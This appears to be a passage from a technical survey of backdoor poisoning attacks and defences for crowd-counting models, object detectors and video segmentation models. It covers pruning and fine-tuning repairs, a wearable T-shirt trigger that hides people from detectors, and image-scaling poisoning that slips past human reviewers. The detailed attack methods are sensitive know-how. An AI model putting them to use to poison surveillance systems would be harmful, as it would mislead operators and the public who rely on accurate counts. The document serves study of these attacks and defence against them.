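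The triggered ratio rose to 0.95, which looks like a cure. But the average error on clean images rose from 92.41 to 415.55 people, and the clean ratio rose to 1.83. (The text prints 1.83 as a second triggered ratio, which must be a mistake, because it says the figure was originally close to 1. The size of the error also fits: on images that average 501 people, an 83% overcount would be about 416 people.)

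The two ratios together show that the backdoor was still there. For a crowd of 500, the pruned model would report about 915 people in dry weather and 475 under the rain overlay, so the trigger still removed nearly half the count. The triggered reading was almost right only because the overcount and the backdoor's undercount roughly cancelled. A buyer could correct the overcount by dividing every reading by 1.83, but the triggered ratio would then fall to 0.52.

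Pruning weakened the backdoor. The model's count with the overlay was 28% of its count without it before pruning, and 52% after. An unpoisoned CSRNet on the same dataset gives 77%, because the overlay itself hides some people. By this rough measure, pruning removed about half of the backdoor's effect, but it also made the counter useless.

Sun and colleagues don't say whether these figures come from pruning or fine-pruning. Plain pruning seems likelier, because fine-tuning on clean images penalises the kind of overcount that remained. They also pruned more aggressively than the original method does. A defender who followed the original stopping rule would have stopped long before the clean error more than quadrupled, and might have ended up with an accurate counter that still had the backdoor.

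Adversarial neuron pruning helped even less. After 2,000 rounds the triggered ratio was 0.25, against 0.21 with no defence, and accuracy on clean images was much worse. The small improvement is doubtful, because Sun and colleagues elsewhere report an undefended ratio of 0.29 for the same settings.

They conclude that the backdoor shares its neurons with normal counting. This is plausible for a backdoor that scales the count. A face recogniser can ignore the face once it detects the sunglasses that trigger its backdoor, but a counter that reports a fifth of every crowd still has to find the crowd. Liu and colleagues had already suggested that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate, which would explain an undercount well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor and the normal task shared neurons only when the attacker controlled the training, but in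 a counter, poisoned data alone may be enough.

However, Sun and colleagues inferred the sharing from the failure of the defences and did not measure which neurons respond to rain. Adversarial neuron pruning may have failed for another reason. Amplifying any neuron that helps to draw the density map changes the total, so the search for sensitive neurons may simply find the ones that detect heads.

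Pruning can also activate a backdoor. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone prunes or otherwise compresses the model. A buyer who prunes a suspect model therefore needs to retest it.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

If the backdoor shares neurons with normal counting, fine-tuning should work better than pruning, because training on clean images would change those neurons. This held for the traffic-sign detector, where fine-tuning alone hardly affected the ordinary backdoor but cut the success rate of the one with shared neurons from 90% to 42%. The spoken-digit recogniser did not show this pattern, so the traffic-sign result is only a reason to try fine-tuning.

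Luo tried to remove the backdoor from the CSRNet and CLIP-EBC models poisoned with the Hello Kitty overlay by training each model on 440 clean images for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The images were the 400 original training images from ShanghaiTech B, with their true labels, and 40 images from ShanghaiTech A.

Luo's 10% criterion for success mixes small errors with large ones, but a breakdown by size separates them. The table adds up that breakdown, and its last two columns include only errors of more than 30%.

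| Model | Change to the annotations | Success before | Success after | Errors over 30%, before | Errors over 30%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | Remove 100 heads | 95.9% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 3.5% |
| CSRNet | Halve the heads | 93.7% | 37.3% | 42.4% | 2.2% |
| CSRNet | Double the heads | 88.6% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 6.6% |
| CSRNet | Add 100 heads | 21.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| CLIP-EBC | Remove 100 heads | 95.6% | 19.6% | 61.8% | 0.9% |
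| CLIP-EBC | Halve the heads | 59.8% | 26.6% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-EBC | Double the heads | 99.1% | 2.5% | 89.9% | 0.6% |
| CLIP-EBC | Add 100 heads | 37.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated undercounts of more than 30% in the CSRNet trained to remove heads, although the attack's success rate fell only from 95.9% to 74.4%. The counter still missed between 10% and 30% of the people on 71% of the triggered images. The overlay itself probably caused some of these errors, but not all, because the CSRNet trained to halve the heads was tested with the same overlay and made errors of that size on only 35% of the images after fine-tuning.

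CLIP-EBC recovered much better from the same attack, with a drop from 95.6% to 19.6%. Luo fine-tuned it at ten times CSRNet's learning rate, so each step could change the weights more. This may explain the better recovery, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

The unchanged 21.2% for adding 100 heads to CSRNet says little about the defence, because it may have been normal error from the start.

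Luo's summary figures differ from the breakdown in several places. The two initial success rates for doubling the heads on CSRNet are sums of different error bands. The 86.7% rate is the sum of the three smallest bands, and the 54.4% rate is the sum of the middle two. How much fine-tuning reduced success depends on which bands are counted. The reduction is about half from a starting rate of 54.4%, and more than two-thirds from 88.6%, the sum of all four bands.

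Some of the summary's figures after fine-tuning don't match the breakdown. For halving the heads on CSRNet, the summary gives 27.3%, ten points below the breakdown. For doubling them on CLIP-EBC, it gives 26.6%, while the breakdown gives 2.5%. The 26.6% may have been copied from the next row by mistake, because it is exactly the breakdown's total for halving. The abstract also states that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 66.5%, but that is the final accuracy of one of the CSRNets. The largest gain was from 40.5% to 75.0%.

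### Is it better than starting again?

Luo's defender has all 400 clean originals and could train a new counter on them, which would have no backdoor to remove. Liu and colleagues consider fine-tuning attractive only if it takes much less computing than retraining. In their tests, fine-tuning AlexNet, an older image classifier, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch took more than six days. Luo trained CSRNet for 100 epochs to create the backdoor and another 100 to weaken it, so the repair took as much training as a new model would. For CLIP-EBC, it took about two-thirds as much.

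A model retrained on the same 440 images is therefore the obvious comparison, and Luo did not include one. This comparison would also show how many of the remaining errors the backdoor causes, because the overlay and ordinary mistakes must cause some of them.

Luo also fine-tuned unpoisoned models, and their clean accuracy rose too, from 64.6% to 67.7% for CSRNet and from 76.6% to 82.6% for CLIP-EBC. Part of the improvement in the poisoned models therefore probably came from the extra training, not from removing the backdoor.

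Fine-tuning would be more useful to a buyer with no access to the original data. Testing that case would mean fine-tuning a poisoned counter on 20 or 40 clean frames from the buyer's own camera and comparing it with a model trained only on those frames. Luo's experiment shows that a large clean dataset can weaken a counting backdoor, but not whether a small one would.

### Defending models with continuous outputs

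A density-map counter is a regression model, so it outputs continuous values rather than classes. In *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why defences for classifiers work badly on regression models.

One difficulty is the number of possible targets. To check a ten-class model for a backdoor, a defender can find the smallest change that sends every image to a given class, and repeat this for all ten classes. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. A regression model has infinitely many possible outputs, so the defender cannot check them one by one.

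The other reason concerns the last step of the calculation. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few strongly active neurons can decide the result and the rest stop mattering. In a typical regression model, each output is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the last hidden layer:

y = w · h + b = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α + b,

where h lists the neurons' activations, w their weights, b is a constant and α is the angle between h and w. A backdoor has to work through the whole sum, so it is less likely to sit in a few neurons that a defender can cut out.

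Du and colleagues worked on models that estimate where a person is looking or which way their head is turned. In the attack they studied, the model gives one fixed answer, such as a particular gaze direction, whenever the trigger is present. In the backdoored models, α was nearly the same for all triggered images, with a variance at most 8% of that on clean images.

DRMGuard looks for a trigger with this effect. It trains a second network to alter clean images so that the model's answers become as similar as possible. The training also keeps the alterations small and the angles close together. An extra weighting stops the search from blotting out the eyes, which would also make the answers alike. If the average alteration is below 3% of a reference value taken from the clean images, DRMGuard classifies the model as backdoored. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean images,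 keep their true labels, and fine-tune the model on the images with and without the trigger.

Du and colleagues tested DRMGuard on sets of ten clean and ten backdoored models. On one gaze dataset, it classified 95% of the models correctly for each of four attacks. For one of those attacks on three other datasets, its accuracy was 70%, 85% and 100%. In the 70% case, it wrongly flagged four of the ten clean models as backdoored, which would be a serious problem for a buyer screening suppliers.

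They also compared repair methods on gaze models with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. The figures are the average angles between the estimated and true gaze directions on triggered images.

| Repair | Error with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 15.90° |
| DRMGuard | 3.29° |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.32° |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 13.13° |
| Fine-pruning | 16.82° |

As with the counting models, pruning did little and fine-tuning did a lot. The defender here had only a tenth of the dataset, which is closer to a buyer's position than Luo's set-up. But that tenth is about 4,500 labelled photographs, more than ten times the size of the whole ShanghaiTech B training set. Reconstructing the trigger improved on plain fine-tuning by only about one degree.

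### Would DRMGuard work on a counter?

Du and colleagues did not test DRMGuard on density maps, and the published counting attacks violate its main assumption, that a backdoor gives all triggered inputs similar outputs. Du and colleagues cite the rain attack as an example of a backdoor with a fixed target output, but Sun and colleagues fixed the ratio of the reported count to the true count. With a target ratio of 0.2, the counter should report 100 for a crowd of 500 and 10 for a crowd of 50. Triggered counts therefore vary as widely as the crowds do, and nothing in DRMGuard's search for a change that makes all outputs alike would favor the rain. The assumption would hold for a backdoor that erased every crowd, since every triggered map would be blank.

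The size of the trigger may be less of an obstacle. DRMGuard also identified 95% of models correctly in tests with two attacks that spread a pattern over the whole image. A version for counting models would have to search for a small change that multiplies every count by the same factor, and rule out the trivial answer of changing nothing, which multiplies every count by 1.

Attacks on other kinds of models can also shift the output by a relative amount. *6DAttack* (2025) describes a backdoor that shifts each estimate of an object's position and orientation by a set offset. A search for one fixed output would presumably miss this backdoor too.

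Later work on defending regression models has also focused on gaze. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends gaze estimation models, whose developers often have to use training data from unverified public datasets. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) tested repairs on models that predict the path of a person's gaze across an image. Neither fine-pruning nor neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the repair, removed the backdoors while keeping the model usable. For counting models, *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (Wu, 2024) offers guaranteed limits on the error that tiny pixel changes can cause, which addresses evasion attacks but not poisoning.

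CLIP-EBC may be easier to defend than other counters because it sorts counts into a limited number of ranges. A defender could treat each range as a class and search for a trigger that makes the model choose it, as with an ordinary classifier. Luo's experiments did not include such a search.

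## Object detectors poisoned to miss, invent or mislabel people and vehicles

A detector outputs a separate box for each person or vehicle, so a backdoor can act on one object at a time. A poisoned detector can miss a person wearing the trigger and still count everyone else, while a poisoned density-map counter needs a trigger that covers the frame. Researchers have tested such wearable triggers with real clothes and cameras, so the evidence for physical triggers is much stronger for detectors than for crowd counters.

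### Four attacks on boxes

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four attacks that later studies still use as a reference. The attacker publishes a dataset with altered images and annotations but has no access to training. The trigger is a small chessboard pattern blended into the image at half strength, and the target class is "person".

The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and YOLOv3, which predicts boxes in one step. The table shows the counts a box counter would give for a scene with four cars and two people if one trigger were present and the attack worked perfectly. Each of the last two columns gives the measured success rate first on PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection with 20 object classes, and then on the larger COCO.

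| Attack | Change to the annotations | Report for four cars and two people | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Add a "person" box around a trigger placed at random | 4 cars, 3 people | 10% | 98.1%, 95.4% | 98.3%, 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | Relabel each object that carries a trigger as "person" | 3 cars, 3 people | 30% | 88.2%, 62.8% | 75.7%, 59.4% |
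| Global misclassification | Put one trigger in a corner and relabel every object as "person" | 0 cars, 6 people | 30% | 61.5%, 47.4% | 75.7%, 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | Delete the box of each person who carries a trigger | 4 cars, 1 person | 20% | 67.3%, 80.0% | 55.3%, 57.4% |

(One of the two 75.7% figures may be a copying error, because Chan and colleagues write that the global attack always did worse than the regional one.)

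Chan and colleagues found it easier to make a detector invent a person than miss one. A trigger of nine by nine pixels was enough to create a false person, and the false boxes had an average confidence above 0.95, so a stricter confidence threshold would not remove them. Making a person disappear required a trigger about three times as wide and still worked less often. The researchers suggest this is because the network can create a box by memorising the trigger, but to remove one it must learn that the trigger cancels a person's features. Unpoisoned detectors missed fewer than 5% of people carrying the trigger, so the pattern was not simply hiding them from view.

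The effect on a count also depends on the software that processes the detector's output. A sticker on a wall that produces a false person adds one to every count of the people present, but it doesn't affect a count of people crossing a line, because the false person never moves. A traffic system that ignores boxes outside the road would ignore a false vehicle on the pavement. A trigger on a moving vehicle avoids both limits because the false object moves along the road with it. Regional misclassification leaves the total number of boxes unchanged, so a check on that total would not detect it. If a car is relabelled as something other than a vehicle, a signal controller that uses only the vehicle count would receive a count that is one too low.

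Disappearance attacks seem to need many examples of the target class. When the target was "sheep", the attack hid only 37.2% of the sheep, and there were so few sheep that only 1% of the images could be poisoned. People are the most common objects in these datasets, so an attacker who wants to hide them would not face this shortage.

Chan and colleagues also trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, as a buyer of pre-trained weights might. After fine-tuning, object generation still worked on 93.8% of triggers with Faster R-CNN and 92.1% with YOLOv3, and disappearance worked on 63.0% and 50.9% of people. The success rates of the two misclassification attacks fell to between 14% and 18%. They attribute the fall to classes that look different in the two collections. For example, VOC also labels computer monitors as "tv", and only 5% of objects in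 that class still turned into people. For cars, the rate was 38%, so the backdoor would remain more effective against a traffic agency than the average rate indicates.

### Double labels and phantom boxes

Some of these success rates are less informative about counts than they appear. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the regional misclassification attack on COCO and checked whether the true label had disappeared. FCOS, another one-step detector, gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of the triggered objects but also kept the true label on 75.9% of them. Faster R-CNN kept it on 44.7%. Software that removes duplicates usually compares only boxes of the same class, so both boxes remain. A car that is also labelled as a person still counts as one vehicle but adds one to the pedestrian count, so the attack has the same effect as object generation.

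In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a disappearance attack meant to hide objects of any class by poisoning 5% of the training data. They put a white patch in the middle of randomly chosen objects and set the width and height of those objects' boxes to zero. They argue that a reviewer would tolerate this because annotators often miss boxes in busy images. On test images with the patch, Faster R-CNN's average precision at 50% overlap was 20.1 after poisoning, compared with 55.3 for an unpoisoned detector.

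But average precision falls both when a detector misses objects and when it draws extra or misplaced boxes. Dunnett and colleagues found that detectors poisoned in this way often drew duplicate boxes, or phantom boxes next to the object, probably because of the zero-size annotations. Faster R-CNN missed only 44.4% of the objects carrying the trigger. A system that counts objects with such a detector could even report too many.

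Dunnett and colleagues propose a stronger attack, BadDet+, whose attacker also controls the training. For every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object, they add a penalty to the training error:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)],

where z is the network's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a limit that the attacker sets, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If z is 5 below the limit, the penalty is less than 0.01. At the limit it is 0.69, and at 5 above the limit it is about 5. The network therefore learns to keep the true class's score low whenever the trigger is present. It then reports the attacker's class if the attacker relabelled the object, or nothing if the attacker deleted the box.

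The next table gives the share of triggered objects that vanished from the detector's output, with average precision on clean images in brackets. DINO is a newer, more accurate detector built on the transformer architecture that most large recent models use.

| Attack | Attacker controls | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – (39.2) | – (37.0) | – (50.4) |
| Boxes set to zero size | Data | 28.7% (37.6) | 44.4% (20.4) | 97.9% (41.6) |
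| Boxes deleted | Data | 35.1% (37.3) | 39.7% (36.6) | 97.4% (38.0) |
| BadDet+ | Data and training | 97.0% (38.0) | 98.5% (36.1) | 97.6% (44.4) |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor. The results for FCOS and Faster R-CNN support this, but with DINO, poisoned data alone hid more than 97% of the objects. A newer detector is evidently not always harder to poison. However, the attack lowered DINO's precision on clean images by 9 to 12 points, a drop that a buyer should notice if they can compare the model with an unpoisoned copy.

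### Disabling the detector for a whole scene

The attacks so far mostly affect the object that carries the trigger. In *Detector Collapse*, one trigger anywhere in view disrupts detection across the entire scene. The attacker controls the whole training process and changes the training objective, not the labels.

One version, called Sponge, fills the output with false boxes. The attacker rewards the network for treating background as objects and for giving them enough confidence to pass the threshold. A third term shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and non-maximum suppression deletes fewer of them. The extra boxes also take longer to process, so the system may fall behind the live video. The other version, Blinding, trains the network to treat everything as background when the trigger appears. Faster R-CNN lost about 99.9% of its performance on VOC.

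A Sponge attack would make a counting system report an absurdly high total, and a Blinding attack would make it report a total near zero. Both are easier to notice than one missing person, and would suit an attacker who wants to disable a camera more than one who wants believable figures. Automatic inspection may have more trouble detecting them, since *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the scanner ODSCAN fails when an attack does not link a particular victim class to a target class.

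### A T-shirt as the trigger

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough physical tests. They trained detectors to overlook anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. They bought the shirt online for about $3.50.

To make the poisoned data, they filmed three volunteers in the blue shirt and in black and yellow versions of it. They cut the videos into about 500 frames, drew a box around everyone except the person in blue, and added the frames to 14,041 ordinary VOC images. They did not have to edit any pictures. Because people in black and yellow still had boxes, the network learned to react to the combination of the bear on the shirt and the blue color, rather than to the bear alone.

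Mean average precision on clean images fell only from 86.2 to 86.1 for YOLOv3 and stayed at 76.5 for CenterNet, another one-step detector.

Ma and colleagues then filmed 19 test videos on an iPhone, with wearers who did not appear in the poisoned images. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if no predicted box overlapped the wearer's position by at least 50%.

| Scene | Videos | Distance | Light | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
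|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 1–2 m | Normal indoor | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | 1 | Up to 5 m | Indoor, partly backlit | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera circling a person | 1 | Up to 1 m | Normal indoor | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open outdoor area | 5 | Up to 7 m | Sunshine | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance, walking in | 3 | Up to 8 m | Dark to light | 100% | 100% | 100% |
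| Basketball court, over ten people | 3 | 1–10 m | Bright sunshine | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Indoor crowd | 2 | Up to 4 m | Dim indoor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining video shows people walking away from the camera at the car park. The detectors still found the other people in these scenes, as well as bicycles, chairs and plants.

Neither crowds nor distances of up to 10 metres changed the attack's success rate much. The lowest rates came from indoor videos at close range, which Ma and colleagues attribute to poor light. The success rates in difficult light depend on 50 extra poisoned images, taken in bad light or from far away. Without them, the average success rate against YOLOv3 was 85.9% instead of 97.9%, and the rate in one basketball video was 58.2% instead of 100%. If Ma and colleagues chose these images after seeing where the attack failed, the final figures somewhat overstate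 its success, although a real attacker who knew the site could prepare in the same way.

The direction the wearer faces matters more. The bear is on the front of the blue shirt, so a camera behind the wearer can't film it. In the video of people walking away, the detectors found everyone, so the attack's success rate was 0%. Ma and colleagues left this video out of the averages because the trigger was out of view. They seem to have left out similar frames elsewhere, since in one indoor video the wearer turns through a full circle and the attack's success rate against CenterNet is still 100%. The table therefore shows how well the shirt works while the bear is visible. A camera facing an entrance films people from the front as they enter and from behind as they leave, so its counter might miss the wearer arriving but count them leaving.

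The 11,800 test frames are also weaker evidence than 11,800 independent images would be. The videos last about 4 to 22 seconds at 60 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. In effect, Ma and colleagues tested one shirt in 19 short scenes. They varied the direction people faced but did not report varying the camera's height, and many surveillance cameras look down from a pole or ceiling.

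They compare these results with evasion attacks that use printed patterns. Success rates for the published patterns range from 17% to 64%, but these were measured on different test footage and an older version of YOLO, so the comparison is rough. The backdoor's clearer advantage is that the attacker can choose any garment, whereas an evasion pattern has to be generated by optimisation and tends to look strange.

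#### Faster R-CNN

The same poisoned data mostly failed on Faster R-CNN, with an average success rate of 14.3%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the detector's first stage, which trains on a random sample of background regions. A person without a bounding box counts as background, but the sample seldom includes that person, so the network rarely trains on the false example.

They solved this by taking control of the training. They kept the correct box around the wearer but used the matching regions as examples of background instead of an object. They also added a training term that made the network's internal features for the wearer resemble those for a plain block of colour. The average rose to 94.0%.

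Chan and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can hide people from Faster R-CNN, with rates of 67% and 80%. They poisoned 20% of the images, compared with about 3% here, which may explain the difference.

#### Backdoored pre-trained weights

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a customer downloads a backdoored CenterNet and retrains it on clean data to recognise two more classes, elephants and stop signs. After 100 passes through that data, the shirt's average success rate had fallen from 98.95% to 78.54%.

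The rate stayed at 100% in the four videos filmed entirely within 2 metres, but averaged 71% in the other twelve, with a low of 53%. Retraining seems to have weakened the backdoor most where the shirt is small in the image.

Hiding a person in 71% of frames may not fool a counter. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross the view appears in 600 frames at 60 frames per second, and the detector would still draw a box in about 170 of them. A tracker could well link enough of these boxes to assign the person an ID and count them. An alarm that needs only one detection would go off almost immediately. Ma and colleagues measured success by frame and did not connect a tracker, so their experiments don't show how often the shirt would change a total.

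### Poisoned images with correct annotations

A careful reviewer could have caught this attack, because about 500 frames showed an obvious person without a box. *TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack that can get past such a reviewer, because every visible object in the poisoned images has a correct box. The attacker supplies these images but has no other influence on the training.

The attack exploits the way training software shrinks photographs, often to 416 by 416 pixels, before they reach the detector. Common shrinking methods ignore many of the original pixels. If each side becomes five times shorter, every new pixel replaces 25 old ones, but a simple form of linear interpolation uses at most four of them. An attacker can alter those few pixels so that they form a different picture when the software shrinks the image, while the other pixels keep the full-size image looking normal.

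The attacker starts with a small photograph, T, which includes a person in the trigger shirt. An ordinary photo-editing tool removes the person from a larger copy, S, and fills the gap with background. The attacker then looks for the smallest change Δ to S that makes the shrunken result match T:

minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |shrink(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where ε is the largest difference allowed. The reviewer sees S + Δ, perhaps a street with a bicycle and a passer-by, both correctly boxed. The detector trains on something very close to T, where a person in a blue shirt stands in the same street without a box.

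To make the detector mislabel the wearer instead of missing them, the attacker puts another object in the gap, such as a dining table, and labels it correctly. When the image shrinks, the wearer appears in place of the table, but the annotation keeps the table's label.

The copy has to show the same scene. When the attacker hid T in an unrelated photograph, the boxes no longer matched the objects in the shrunken image. The detector then also missed other people, and often bicycles, whenever the wearer was in view.

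Twenty poisoned images among 14,041 (0.14%) were enough to hide the wearer from YOLOv4 in most frames of 16 real videos. The result depended heavily on which twenty images were poisoned. Of ten detectors trained with different random sets, one reached 94.3% and another only 59.0%. The better set had more people facing the camera and a more even spread of locations.

*TransCAB* bases a rule for choosing images on this and reports success rates of 90.0%, 94.3% and 90.8% for three sets that follow it. The 94.3% rate matches that of the best random set to two decimal places. If they are the same set, only the other two sets test the rule. Even with chosen images, success rates for individual videos ranged from 52% to 100%.

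The attacker has to know the detector's input size and how images are shrunk to fit it, but most developers use one of a few defaults. Sixty poisoned images would cover the three common sizes for YOLOv4. The attacker does not have to know exactly which detector the victim will train, although twenty poisoned images made for YOLOv4 worked only 36.1% of the time on CenterNet. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 70 images, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on both detectors.

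A reviewer could catch this method by looking at the images after shrinking, when the person without a bounding box becomes visible. Shrinking the images in two steps, through a random intermediate size, destroys the hidden picture.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) measured how the attack's success varies with the poisoning rate. They pasted a picture of a face onto people in COCO images, scaled it to each person's size, and trained YOLOv5 to miss anyone marked with it.

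| Poisoning rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57.53% | 78.25% | 84.99% | 85.86% | 87.63% | 89.97% |

An attacker gains little by poisoning more than 5%, since ten times as much poisoning adds only five percentage points. These rates are percentages of boxes, not images, so they can't be compared with the 0.14% in *TransCAB*. The tests were digital.

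This attacker controls both the training algorithm and the data, then offers the finished detector for download, so the figures don't show what someone who only supplies data could achieve. A data supplier might get similar results, because the basic version of the attack trains on the poisoned images with a fairly ordinary objective, but Qian and colleagues did not test a victim who trains the detector independently.

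Control over training matters more for the main method, which makes the backdoor less sensitive to light, blur and rain. At each step, the attacker searches for the disturbance to the trigger that most helps the detector find the person again, then trains the detector to miss the person anyway.

They tested it with a real T-shirt that had the face printed on it. In nine videos, filmed indoors and on a roof, the detector missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of frames, about 60% on average. A backdoored detector without the special training missed the wearer in 3% to 22% of frames, and an unpoisoned one in 5% or less. Rain did not weaken the attack, which had a higher average miss rate on the wet roof than on the sunny one.

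This is well below the success rate that Ma and colleagues reached with simpler training, most likely because the poisoned data differed. They filmed people wearing the actual shirt, with its folds and shadows, whereas Qian and colleagues pasted a flat picture onto existing photographs. An attacker who can film the trigger in advance may have less need to control the training.

Qian and colleagues also used computer-generated scenes to vary one condition at a time. The success rate fell from 100% at 2 metres to 79% at 12 metres. Turning the wearer by 30 degrees lowered it to 75%, and by 60 degrees to 29%. These rates are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images. Still, the sharp drop with angle fits what happened with the bear.

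### Newer triggers

Recent work has tried to make physical triggers less dependent on position and viewpoint. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger. The attacker photographs it from several angles and inserts it into the training images at many places and sizes, and the backdoor reportedly works for cameras at different distances and angles. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between several objects as the trigger, which can affect more than one of them at once. A guard or reviewer looking for a suspicious sticker or garment would find nothing unusual.

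An attacker can also use different triggers in training and at the camera. In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one network to produce a faint pattern for the poisoned images and another to produce a visible patch that triggers the same behavior in the finished detector. They assumed the attacker controls only part of the data. Because the patch does not appear in the training images, someone who found it at a junction could not use it to search for the poisoned ones. In tests on YOLOv5 and YOLOv7, the invisible pattern reduced average precision by up to 84.5% and the visible patch by up to 70.0%. Some of that loss could come from extra boxes, so the figures do not show how many objects disappeared.

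### Trackers and video segmentation models

Research on backdoors in trackers is less directly relevant to counting. Luo and colleagues took the size of their white patch from *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, a 2022 attack on trackers that follow one object a user has marked in the first frame. Traffic counters use a different kind of tracker. Simple versions link the detector's boxes by position and overlap and have no trained component to poison, so an attacker would target the detector. Some also use a trained network to compare the appearance of objects, which could in principle carry a backdoor.

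Video segmentation models outline an object exactly and follow the outline through a video. The best-known is SAM2, a large pre-trained model that the user prompts with a point on the object, a box around it, or a complete outline (a mask) in the first frame. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make SAM2 return an empty outline whenever a trigger was in the frame.

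Zhang and colleagues adapted four older attacks, including the patch from *BadNets*, and poisoned 5% of the training frames, but the attacks had almost no effect on SAM2. On DAVIS, a standard set of 150 videos, SAM2 returned an empty outline for at most 4.0% of triggered frames with a point prompt and for none with a box or mask. With a point prompt, the rate was already 2.1% after clean training.

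A comparison of gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a network's weights, may explain why the *BadNets* patch failed on SAM2. Frames with and without the trigger mostly pushed the image encoder, which turns each frame into internal features, in similar directions. The encoder therefore did not learn to tell them apart, and the model's attention stayed on the object in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then split the attack into two stages, which requires the attacker to control the fine-tuning. They first trained the encoder to give all triggered frames nearly the same features, while leaving the features of clean frames unchanged. Next, they trained the decoder, which draws the outline, to return nothing when it received those shared features. The best success rates on DAVIS were 95.3% with a point prompt, 94.1% with a box and 66.1% with a mask. Training only the decoder achieved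 3.9% with a point prompt, so the change to the encoder is essential.

The backdoored model was noticeably worse on clean video. With a box prompt, its score on a standard measure combining overlap and outline accuracy fell from 0.729 to 0.583. Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved, partly because older attacks lowered the score just as much, but a buyer who compared the model with a cleanly trained SAM2 would probably disagree.

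The prompt seems to have protected SAM2 from the older attacks by giving it the object's location. Even the two-stage attack worked less often when the prompt was a complete outline. Size and pre-training probably don't explain the protection, since CLIP-EBC, the crowd counter built on a large pre-trained model, readily learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and so did DINO. In a camera system without a human operator, the prompt would probably come from a detector. If a poisoned detector missed the person in the blue shirt, SAM2 would get no prompt for that person and could not track them.

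## Inspecting detectors and filtering their input

A detector backdoored to miss anyone wearing a particular T-shirt works normally on ordinary test footage, so testing on that footage won't reveal the backdoor. To find it, a buyer could screen the training images, inspect the finished model, or check each frame as it arrives from the camera. Which of these the buyer can do depends largely on what the supplier provides.

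| Point of defence | What the defender needs | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | The images, and a small sample known to be clean | The supplier delivers only a trained model |
| Finished model | The model's weights, or its raw predictions before the removal of duplicate boxes | The detector runs on the supplier's server and returns only final boxes |
| Live frames | The chance to alter frames before detection, and the final boxes with their scores | The detector sits inside the camera, or the system has no time for extra processing |

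Abbasi and colleagues consider screening effective against many patch triggers with false labels. Screening does nothing against someone who alters the weights after training. A filter on live frames can in principle stop both kinds of backdoor, but it adds delay and false alarms.

### Screening the training images

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening tool that works without access to any detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture. The network was trained on ordinary COCO photographs, so it rebuilds a street or a dog fairly well but a pasted patch badly. AutoDetect shrinks each image to 320 by 320 pixels, averages the rebuilding error inside a 25-pixel square window at every position, and uses the highest average as the image's score. It flags the image if that score is unusually high compared with the errors on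 clean images. For one small collection of vehicle photographs, 99 clean images were enough to set this baseline, few enough for a person to check by hand.

The usual measure for such tools is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a 25-pixel patch at a random position, AutoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on VOC and 0.941 on the vehicle photographs.

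Smaller patches mostly went undetected. On COCO, the AUROC fell to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one. Shrinking the window to 15 pixels raised the AUROC for the 15-pixel patch to 0.831, but a defender doesn't know the patch size in advance.

Half of AutoDetect's test images were poisoned, whereas a real training set might contain very few. On VOC, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly. If it is equally accurate on clean and poisoned images, and 20 of 14,041 training images are poisoned, it would flag 19 of the 20 along with about 700 clean ones. Checking about 720 images by hand is still much less work than checking all 14,041.

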